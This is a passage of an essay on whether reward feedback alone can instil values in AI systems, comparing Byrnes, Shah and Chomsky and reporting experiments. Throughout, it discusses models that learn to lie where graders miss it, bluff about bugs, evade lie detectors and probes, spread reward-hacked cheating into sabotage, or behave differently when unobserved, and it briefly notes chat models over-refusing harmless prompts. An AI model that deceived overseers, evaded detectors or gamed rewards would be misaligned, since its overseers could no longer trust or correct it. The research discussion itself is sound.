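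Developers could also stage opportunities to misbehave and punish the model for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for trying to escape. The prisoner learns which attempts fail, but he would still leave if the guards were gone and the gate was open. However, the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, so the analogy doesn't explain where the unwanted desire comes from, which the argument is supposed to do. It works better as an argument against using punishment to remove a motive that is already there.

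Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that overseers, including AI assistants, only have to be good enough that the learner can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes answered that his claim was about what the AI would like to do, not what it can get away with. For example, a child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to climb Everest, even though his parents can easily stop him.

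I think Shah's objection reaches further than this reply allows.

If the learner in the made-up scheme is right about fewer than three in four of the lies it thinks are safe, lying loses reward on average, and the policy-gradient rule will make lying less likely rather than strengthen a habit of selective lying. A learner that evaluates imagined outcomes could still come to rate "a lie nobody notices" highly while hardly ever managing one. Byrnes has this second kind of learner in mind, so much of the disagreement depends on which kind of system people build.

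*Honesty Is a Race* gives a measured example of an overseer that is good enough despite a large blind spot. The model has to say whether a program is correct or buggy. Answering "correct" earns a reward of *b*, unchecked. Answering "buggy" earns *r*, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, which it manages with probability *p*. On a buggy program, the honest answer therefore earns *pr* on average and the false one earns *b*, so honesty should survive when *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the code models had a *p* of 0.735 before the reward training. With *r* at 1, the training should keep that model honest if *b* is 0.5 but teach it to call buggy programs correct if *b* is 0.9.

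The prediction held in one direction. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with *pr* above *b* ended with honesty collapsed, but honesty also survived in some runs with *pr* slightly below *b*, because the model got better at finding bugs before bluffing took over. When *pr* was three times *b*, however, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. These results support Shah's argument about behavior, but they can't settle the argument about motives, since a model that cared only about its reward would also report bugs when doing so earned more reward.

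Shah also objected that training rewards a model for what happens within some limited span, so a scheme to gather power should appeal to it only if the scheme pays off within that span. Byrnes replied that people's plans aren't limited in this way, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who is pursuing a thirty-year career plan. He softened his original wording, though, and agrees that short spans probably limit the harm from current training. His son's example shows that a learner can plan much further ahead than the period over which it has been rewarded, but not that its long plans will be bad.

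The objection that seems hardest for Byrnes is that rewards on internal states can be gamed too. A commenter pointed out that unless those states are read perfectly, such a reward also favors following the rules except when the learner can get away with breaking them. Byrnes partly agreed. In 2026 he answered that the brain keeps beliefs and desires apart, and that reward directly changes only the desires. Reward can respond to the belief that a friend is suffering without pushing that belief to change. A language model has no such clean division, so training it on a reading of its internal states can also distort the reading. He added that even the brain's separation can fail in less direct ways.

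### What experiments with lie detectors add

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, came close to testing the fourth premise. They used a detector to help label answers for feedback training, and gave the highest reward to lies that the detector missed. Honesty was never the policy that earned the most reward, yet some of the trained models were mostly honest and others mostly deceptive. Honesty was more likely with an accurate detector, less exploration during training, and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. So a model does not always learn what the reward favors. But these models had already been trained to be honest, which gave them a helpful prior, and the experiment only covered lies that plainly contradicted facts in the prompt.

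*The Obfuscation Atlas* found that penalizing models when a detector picked up internal signs of deception sometimes taught them to evade the detector, but reliably made them honest when the penalties were strong enough.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct claims it had probably made up (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, *Features as Rewards*, 2026). The reward came from probes, small programs that read patterns of activity in the network. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of that reduction depended on tools still running alongside the model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model itself becoming more accurate, while 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, and 13 from those corrections fixing the errors they addressed.

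The probe-based reward and Cundy and Gleave's reward were both arguably still behaviorist by Byrnes's definition. The probes read a frozen copy of the starting model as it processed the learner's text, and Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model. Two learners that wrote the same words for different reasons would therefore have received the same reward.

The first of Byrnes's five premises describes most current rewards, and the second is hardly in doubt. The third is only partly tested, because Højmark and colleagues told their models what the grader wanted and didn't measure how well a model could discover an overseer's lapses on its own. Results with detectors are mixed on the fourth. The fifth has some support from MacDiarmid's experiments, in which rewarded cheating led to sabotage, but a change in the prompt largely prevented that spread, so the spread isn't automatic.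 Nobody can yet test the last three premises on the brain-like system that Byrnes mainly has in mind.

### Advice from a trainer of rats and mice

At Turner's suggestion, a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience with operant conditioning in rodents looked for methods that AI developers might be neglecting. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* lists the results, with the caution that the writer is not an AI researcher.

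The first recommendation is to start feedback early. Newly weaned rats learn arbitrary discriminations faster and more reliably than adults. The writer proposes giving a language model feedback as soon as it shows any recognizably good or bad behavior, in the hope that later learning will build on it. The comparison fits language models only loosely. The suggested explanation for the rats is that young mammals' brains are especially changeable while they depend on their parents, and a network has no comparable period unless its developers create one. A barely trained network also produces little behavior worth rewarding. Li and colleagues did get lasting benefits from teaching values before training on example answers, but they used documents rather than feedback. Bhatia and colleagues found that later preference training could reverse a model's earlier stances almost completely.

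Marking the exact error is more promising. Dog trainers use a clicker, and the neuroscientist uses a beep, to show an animal which action earned the food that arrives a few seconds later. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task, as Redwood Research notes, so a long answer with one bad step may receive the same score as one that is bad throughout. A verdict of right or wrong conveys at most one bit of information, while identifying the first bad step among 1,000 conveys about ten. But extra rewards along the way can distort the goal, as happened with the circling bicycle. Marking errors in a model's written reasoning has another risk. Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment in which penalizing bad plans in the reasoning changed it so that it stopped setting off the monitor.

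When a rat chooses the wrong door, the neuroscientist also shows it where the food was, then repeats the trial at once. For a model, this would mean pointing out a better answer and letting it try again. Developers can repeat a trial more exactly than any animal trainer can, because they can restore the model to its state before the mistake. GRPO already compares several attempts at the same question. But showing the model a better answer is no longer feedback alone, because the trainer is also teaching it what to do.

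The advice to vary irrelevant cues fits AI training best. A dog that learns to sit in a park class may not sit at home, because it can't tell whether the cue was the word, the park or the cookie in the trainer's hand. Trainers therefore change the place, the person and the distractions. Kutasov and colleagues similarly got better results by adding varied instructions and unused tools to their training tasks. The opposite fault is responding to too many cues. Some chat models, for example, refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Dog trainers address this fault by presenting the closest wrong cue alongside the right one before the habit becomes fixed, and developers can easily write such pairs of prompts.

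Extinction, the fading of a learned behavior once rewards stop, fits AI models worst. A puppy trained not to jump on visitors will start again if nobody at home enforces the rule, and the neuroscientist at first expected released models to drift in the same way. Readers pointed out that developers generally fix a model's weights, its internal settings, before release. Unlike the puppy, a model with fixed weights stops learning when the rewards stop. Its behavior can still shift within a long conversation, and further training can overwrite what it learned. The worry about drift will return if future models keep learning from their users. For those models, the neuroscientist suggests allowing quick changes that soon fade, while letting lasting changes happen only very slowly.

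## Do Chomsky's arguments apply to AI values?

In 1959, when no machine could hold a conversation, Chomsky argued that reinforcement could not explain language. Language models now hold conversations, and they learn grammar in pretraining, by predicting text without rewards. Llama 3.1 405B Base had received no feedback training, and although it rambled on after its answer about the president, it wrote in ordinary English.

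Piantadosi (2024) argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that this disproves Chomsky's later claim that children need an inborn grammar. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question. Like the sentence about the barking dog, this one contains "is" twice, and ChatGPT moved the right one to the front. ChatGPT had gone through feedback training, but Piantadosi also cites stricter tests that language models had passed by 2020, before developers commonly used feedback.

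Many linguists believed that no learner could work out such rules from sentences alone unless it started with strong constraints on possible grammars. The models are a counterexample, at least for a learner with enough text. Chesi (2025), who writes from within Chomsky's tradition, accepts in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* that the evidence partly supports Piantadosi.

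The models don't show that children learn the same way. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that children learn from several orders of magnitude less data. A child who heard ten million words a year would need about 1.5 million years to hear as much language as Llama 3 was trained on. Piantadosi replies that most of this text probably teaches a model what words mean, which children can learn partly by looking around them, and that learning grammar alone may take far less. This is plausible, but he offers it as a hypothesis.

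The learner's design also matters. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a 2018 experiment in which networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the wrong rule, based on word order. In 2025, other researchers used the same sentences but changed what the network had to predict, and it learned the right rule.

This does little to support Skinner's theory, because the models learned from examples and not from the consequences of speaking. The policy-gradient rule shows how large that difference is. Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of *p*. Training on prediction raises log *p* on every example. If the model instead had to guess a word and earned a reward of 1 for guessing right, its average adjustment would be in the same direction but only *p* times as large. For a word with a probability of 0.001, that is a thousand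 times smaller. Rewards could teach grammar in principle, but only with an enormous number of scored guesses, which no parent supplies.

### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, objected that language models learn too much. They wrote that an inborn grammar limits which languages people can acquire, while the programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language might put a marker exactly four words after every verb, whereas human grammars depend on phrases and don't count words.

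Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on English and on altered versions of it. GPT-2 had more trouble with the altered versions. The result drew several objections:

- Hunter (2025) pointed out that the experiment never compared a counting rule with a rule based on phrases.
- Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, replied that the difficult languages were simply more complex or, in the hardest case, random.
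- Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the test with nine natural languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version about as easily, and sometimes more easily.

The alterations seem to affect larger models less. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity.

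| Alteration to English | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Part of each sentence reversed | 10% | 3% |
| A marker four words after the verb | 33% | 1% |
| Words shuffled by a fixed rule | 58% | 17% |
| Words shuffled at random | 84% | 39% |

Some of this shrinkage comes from the choice of measure. In bits, the fixed shuffle raised GPT-2's uncertainty about each token from 4.5 to 5.2, an increase of 15%, and Qwen's from 1.30 to 1.53, an increase of 17%. By that measure, the shuffle impaired the larger model at least as much as GPT-2, though the counting rule impaired it much less. The larger models had also gone through ordinary pretraining. Jia and colleagues therefore measured how readily a model already trained on English adapts to scrambled English, which is closer to an adult learning Pig Latin than to a child learning a first language.

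Whether models can stand in for children is still disputed. But if Chomsky and his coauthors are right that models learn any language equally well, then the models' success with English must come from the text, as Piantadosi claims, and not from a built-in preference for human grammar. Their objection counts against treating models as theories of the human mind, but it makes the models better evidence that grammar can be learned.

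### Is prediction a kind of conditioning?

Rothschild partly defends the behaviorists. He counts learning to predict the next word as learning from evaluative feedback, because the word that actually follows lets the algorithm score the model's guess and correct the error. As recently as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that there were principled reasons why networks trained in this gradual way would never explain structured thought, but Rothschild thinks that argument no longer holds.

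His associationism is modest. The networks depend on elaborate designs that no associationist foresaw, and he leaves open how many inborn biases people have. He also says that what the training produces is not associationist, because a trained model at work looks more like something reasoning than something conditioned. If he is correct, Chomsky was right that speakers need more than a store of conditioned responses, but a simple learning process can build what they need.

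Rothschild uses "feedback" in a much broader sense than the one in the feedback-alone claim, covering a teacher's examples as well as a critic's judgments. If every error signal counted as feedback, the claim would be true of nearly any successful training and therefore barely informative. Rothschild himself warns of this, noting that almost any learning problem can be given some evaluative signal.

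Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* that AI inherited behaviorism's faults. They say reinforcement learning ignores the learner's internal structure, as Skinner did, so it can't distinguish a system that has learned a rule from one that has memorized the right responses. They regard human feedback as a patch on a theory that doesn't itself require good behavior. Ptolemy's astronomy similarly relied on an extra assumption to keep Venus near the sun.

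Eponon and colleagues cite models that solve competition mathematics but fail when a question chains two grade-school problems together, and networks that have struggled with puzzles about unfamiliar abstract rules. That evidence is out of date. By late 2026 AI models had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and such a proof combines far more than two familiar steps in a new way. Eponon and colleagues could answer that nothing in the models' design guarantees such success, which is true but a much weaker objection. They are still right that a reward can't distinguish a learner that follows a rule from one that has memorized the same responses, but that doesn't stop a rewarded learner from learning the rule.

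Wechsler and colleagues come closest to the model Skinner wanted, in which grammar develops from Thorndike's law. The speakers in their model see a cat walking in grass and want to mention either the cat or the grass. They can say two separate words ("Cat. Walk.") or join them ("Cat walk."). The probability that a speaker joins the words for a given message is that message's share of all the joined phrases so far, apart from a constant that slows the early stages.

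Suppose speakers want to mention the cat 70% of the time and the grass 30%, and each phrase starts with a count of 1. On average, the count for grass grows as the count for the cat raised to the power 3/7. By the time speakers have said "Cat walk" 1,000 times, they have said "Grass walk" only about 19 times. Someone who wants to mention the cat now joins "cat" to "walk" 98% of the time, while someone who wants to mention the grass joins "grass" to "walk" 2% of the time. Speakers have developed a rule that the word beside "walk" names the walker, without anyone teaching it to them.

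This result is striking, but it owes little to Skinner's ideas. No listener rewards anyone in the model, and Wechsler and colleagues note that their rule can also be read as counting past uses. They also assume which messages people prefer, which forms come easily and which verbs count as similar. Chomsky had criticized Skinner for having no account of similarity. The model explains how a community could develop a convention, which is a different problem from how a child acquires a grammar that already exists.

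### Chomsky's four arguments and the two forms of the claim

Chomsky was arguing against a theory of speech, so we need to check separately whether each of his arguments applies to values. The arguments affect the strong and weak forms of the feedback-alone claim differently.

| Argument from 1959 | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| The terms are vague | Changes form | Changes form |
| Learning happens without reward | Fails | Fails, but casts doubt on the evidence |
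| New cases | Carries over | Carries over in part |
| The learner's own structure | Carries over | The claim already grants it |

Chomsky's complaint that "reinforcement" had lost its meaning does not apply to an engineer's reward, which anyone with access to the training records can look up. The vagueness returns when a developer says what the reward taught. Suppose a developer rewards a model for admitting ignorance about medicine. The developer may say that the reward reinforced honesty if the model later admits ignorance about tax law, or that it reinforced caution about medicine if the model makes up an answer instead. Either explanation comes after the fact, as Skinner's explanation of the remark "Dutch" did.

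Meehl's answer to the charge of circularity also applies here. The developer can name the disposition first and then predict how the model will behave in another situation. Højmark and colleagues made such a test possible. If the late checkpoint of o3 had kept promises out of honesty, new information about the grader's preferences should have made little difference, but it made a very large one. So a claim about what a reward reinforced can have a definite meaning if someone states it before the test. This applies equally to blank and pretrained learners, because in both cases the claim is that feedback instills some particular value.

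Chomsky's examples of unrewarded learning were effective against Skinner's claim that reinforcement shapes all verbal behavior. Language models are a far larger example of such learning than Blodgett's rats. Li and colleagues showed that models can also acquire values without reward, from documents and example answers.

But the feedback-alone claim is that rewards are enough, not that they are necessary. AlphaZero learned chess from rewards, even though chess can also be learned from books. So this argument fails against both forms of the claim.

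Chomsky's argument does weaken the evidence that feedback alone can give an AI its values. A developer who credits reward training for a model's honesty may be making the same mistake as a psychologist who thinks food taught a young thrush to gape. This is a practical worry, because Google DeepMind found that Gemini models behaved much the same before and after reinforcement learning.

**New cases.** Chomsky asked what makes one sentence similar to another. For values, the question is which situations count as the same kind. For example, does lying to a grader resemble lying to a customer, and does cheating on a programming exercise resemble sabotage?

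Rewards can't settle whether a model will be honest in situations that never arise in training. If there are 30 such kinds of situation, and the model either lies or tells the truth in each, there are 2³⁰ possible patterns of conduct, more than a billion, and all fit the training record equally well. A preference for simple patterns, which a blank learner might still have, wouldn't decide between "always tell the truth" and "always please the grader", because both are simple. Chomsky's argument therefore keeps nearly all its force against the strong form.

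A pretrained model has absorbed many human judgments of similarity, so it is much better placed. When Liu and colleagues trained models on some of a party's opinions, the models' answers to other political questions shifted in the same direction. But developers often can't predict which similarities a model will use, which is a problem for the weak form. For example, Jose and Stastny's documents defending cheating made their model worse.

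Chomsky's argument about the learner's own structure applies best to AI values. Given the same rewards, different learners can end up with different dispositions, as the small Claude models did when some had first been trained on text about Claude's constitution. Learners can also differ in what they learn from the same text. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained two kinds of network on ordinary and altered English. GPT-2 mostly learned ordinary English better, while an LSTM, an older design, learned both about equally well. They trained each network only once on each version, so the result is tentative.

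This argument makes the strong form hard to defend, because that form holds that rewards alone give an AI its values. The weak form already assumes a pretrained learner, so a defender can accept the argument and still maintain that feedback supplies the rest. The remaining dispute is over how much pretraining and feedback each contribute.

Pretraining gives a language model much of the prior structure that Chomsky attributed to inheritance. Children get their inborn structure from evolution and can't exchange it, whereas a model learns its structure from text, which a developer can change. Chomsky's argument therefore shows that a learner must bring something to its training, but not that what it brings is innate. Dwyer and Mikhail would need a further argument to show that it is innate, for children as well as for machines.

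The dispute over impossible languages also has a counterpart in AI values. If a learner could acquire any values with equal ease, developers would have to rule out every bad set through training, with no help from the learner's prior. Some results are consistent with this. Bhatia and colleagues could push the same small model almost completely toward supporting abortion or toward opposing it. But Jose and Stastny's model resisted the idea that cheating is harmless, even though it said otherwise when asked. Pretrained models seem to acquire some combinations of values more easily than others, which helps developers who want those combinations.

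### Whether there is a right answer to learn

Chomsky's arguments might seem irrelevant to values, because a learner can make mistakes only if there is something definite to get right. English speakers agree that "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" is wrong, but people disagree about values, and some philosophers doubt that there are moral facts at all.

However, the arguments need only a target, and the developer's intention provides one. A developer who wants a model to tell the truth when nobody is checking can succeed or fail, whether or not moral facts exist. Vaguer aims, such as being fair, provide a less clear target. If a model trained to be fair does something its developers dislike, they may find that they had never agreed on what they wanted.

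The lack of agreement does make values harder to learn from text. Most published sentences are grammatical, so a model that imitates them will usually write grammatically. But those sentences record both kindness and cruelty, so the model learns to write both kindly and cruelly. Piantadosi mentions human feedback only in a footnote, as a way to suppress "the horrible things text on the internet leads models to say". He can explain how models learn grammar without it, but he needs it, or something like it, to explain how they learn acceptable conduct.

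Queloz, a philosopher whom Eponon and colleagues cite, raises another difficulty. When truths form a consistent system, a model can infer new ones from those it has learned. Moral truths may not form such a system, because honesty and kindness can conflict, without any general rule for deciding between them. A model would then have no reliable pattern for filling the gaps in its training. Grammar has irregularities too, but common ones such as "went" appear often in text, while a rare moral dilemma may not appear at all. This seems a good reason to distrust a model's verdicts on hard dilemmas. It matters less for the failures that worry developers most, because we can tell that blackmailing an engineer is wrong without a complete moral system.

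A deeper difference is that people who know English grammar normally use it and have no motive to fake it, while a model can understand a value without acting on it. It can write an excellent essay on honesty and then bluff. If it aims to please a grader, it also has a reason to appear honest whether or not it is. Success with grammar is therefore weak evidence that similar training will succeed with values.

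Chomsky and his coauthors also discussed machine morality directly in 2023, but without using his 1959 arguments. They held that moral thinking means using ethical principles to limit what one might do, and also criticizing those principles. When Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, it summarized both sides and declined to take one. They concluded that such systems are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint".

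One conversation can't support such a general conclusion. As Chomsky and his coauthors note, developers had restricted what ChatGPT would say on controversial subjects, so its evasions may reflect what it was trained to say rather than what such a model can do. But their emphasis on principles has held up fairly well. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training Claude on examples that included ethical reasoning improved its conduct much more than training it on examples of good conduct alone, though the model may only have learned to write like someone who applies principles.

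### What developers can do that parents can't

Children have to learn language from whatever they hear, but a developer can add missing examples to a model's training data, such as a thousand questions like "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Similarly, a developer who worries that a model is honest only about medicine can reward honesty about tax law, engineering and cooking.

This advantage has three limits. Developers have to think of the missing cases. They also have to judge the answers correctly, which the engineer in Friedl and colleagues' example could not do when the bugs were too subtle. And no one can reward a model for what it does unobserved, because rewarding behavior requires observing it. A developer can stage a situation that looks unobserved, but a capable model may recognize the staging.

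Adding data can support the claim that feedback alone can give an AI its values only if the added data is feedback. More rewarded cases qualify, but explanatory documents and sample answers do not, and several of the best results with Claude came from such documents and answers.

Developers can also look inside the model. Futrell and Mahowald describe researchers who find patterns in a network's activity that correspond to grammatical structure, then change those patterns to see whether the output changes as expected. This gives them evidence from inside the model about why it produces a sentence. Skinner refused to look for such evidence, and Chomsky had no way to get it in 1959.

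For values, such evidence could help answer the charge of vagueness. If researchers could identify what a model represents when it keeps a promise, they would not have to infer its motive from its behavior alone. Grammar is easier to study this way because linguists already know much of what to look for, such as which words belong to the same phrase, but no one has as detailed an account of what honesty should look like inside a network. Rewarding models based on such evidence would also bring back the problem of models learning to evade detectors.
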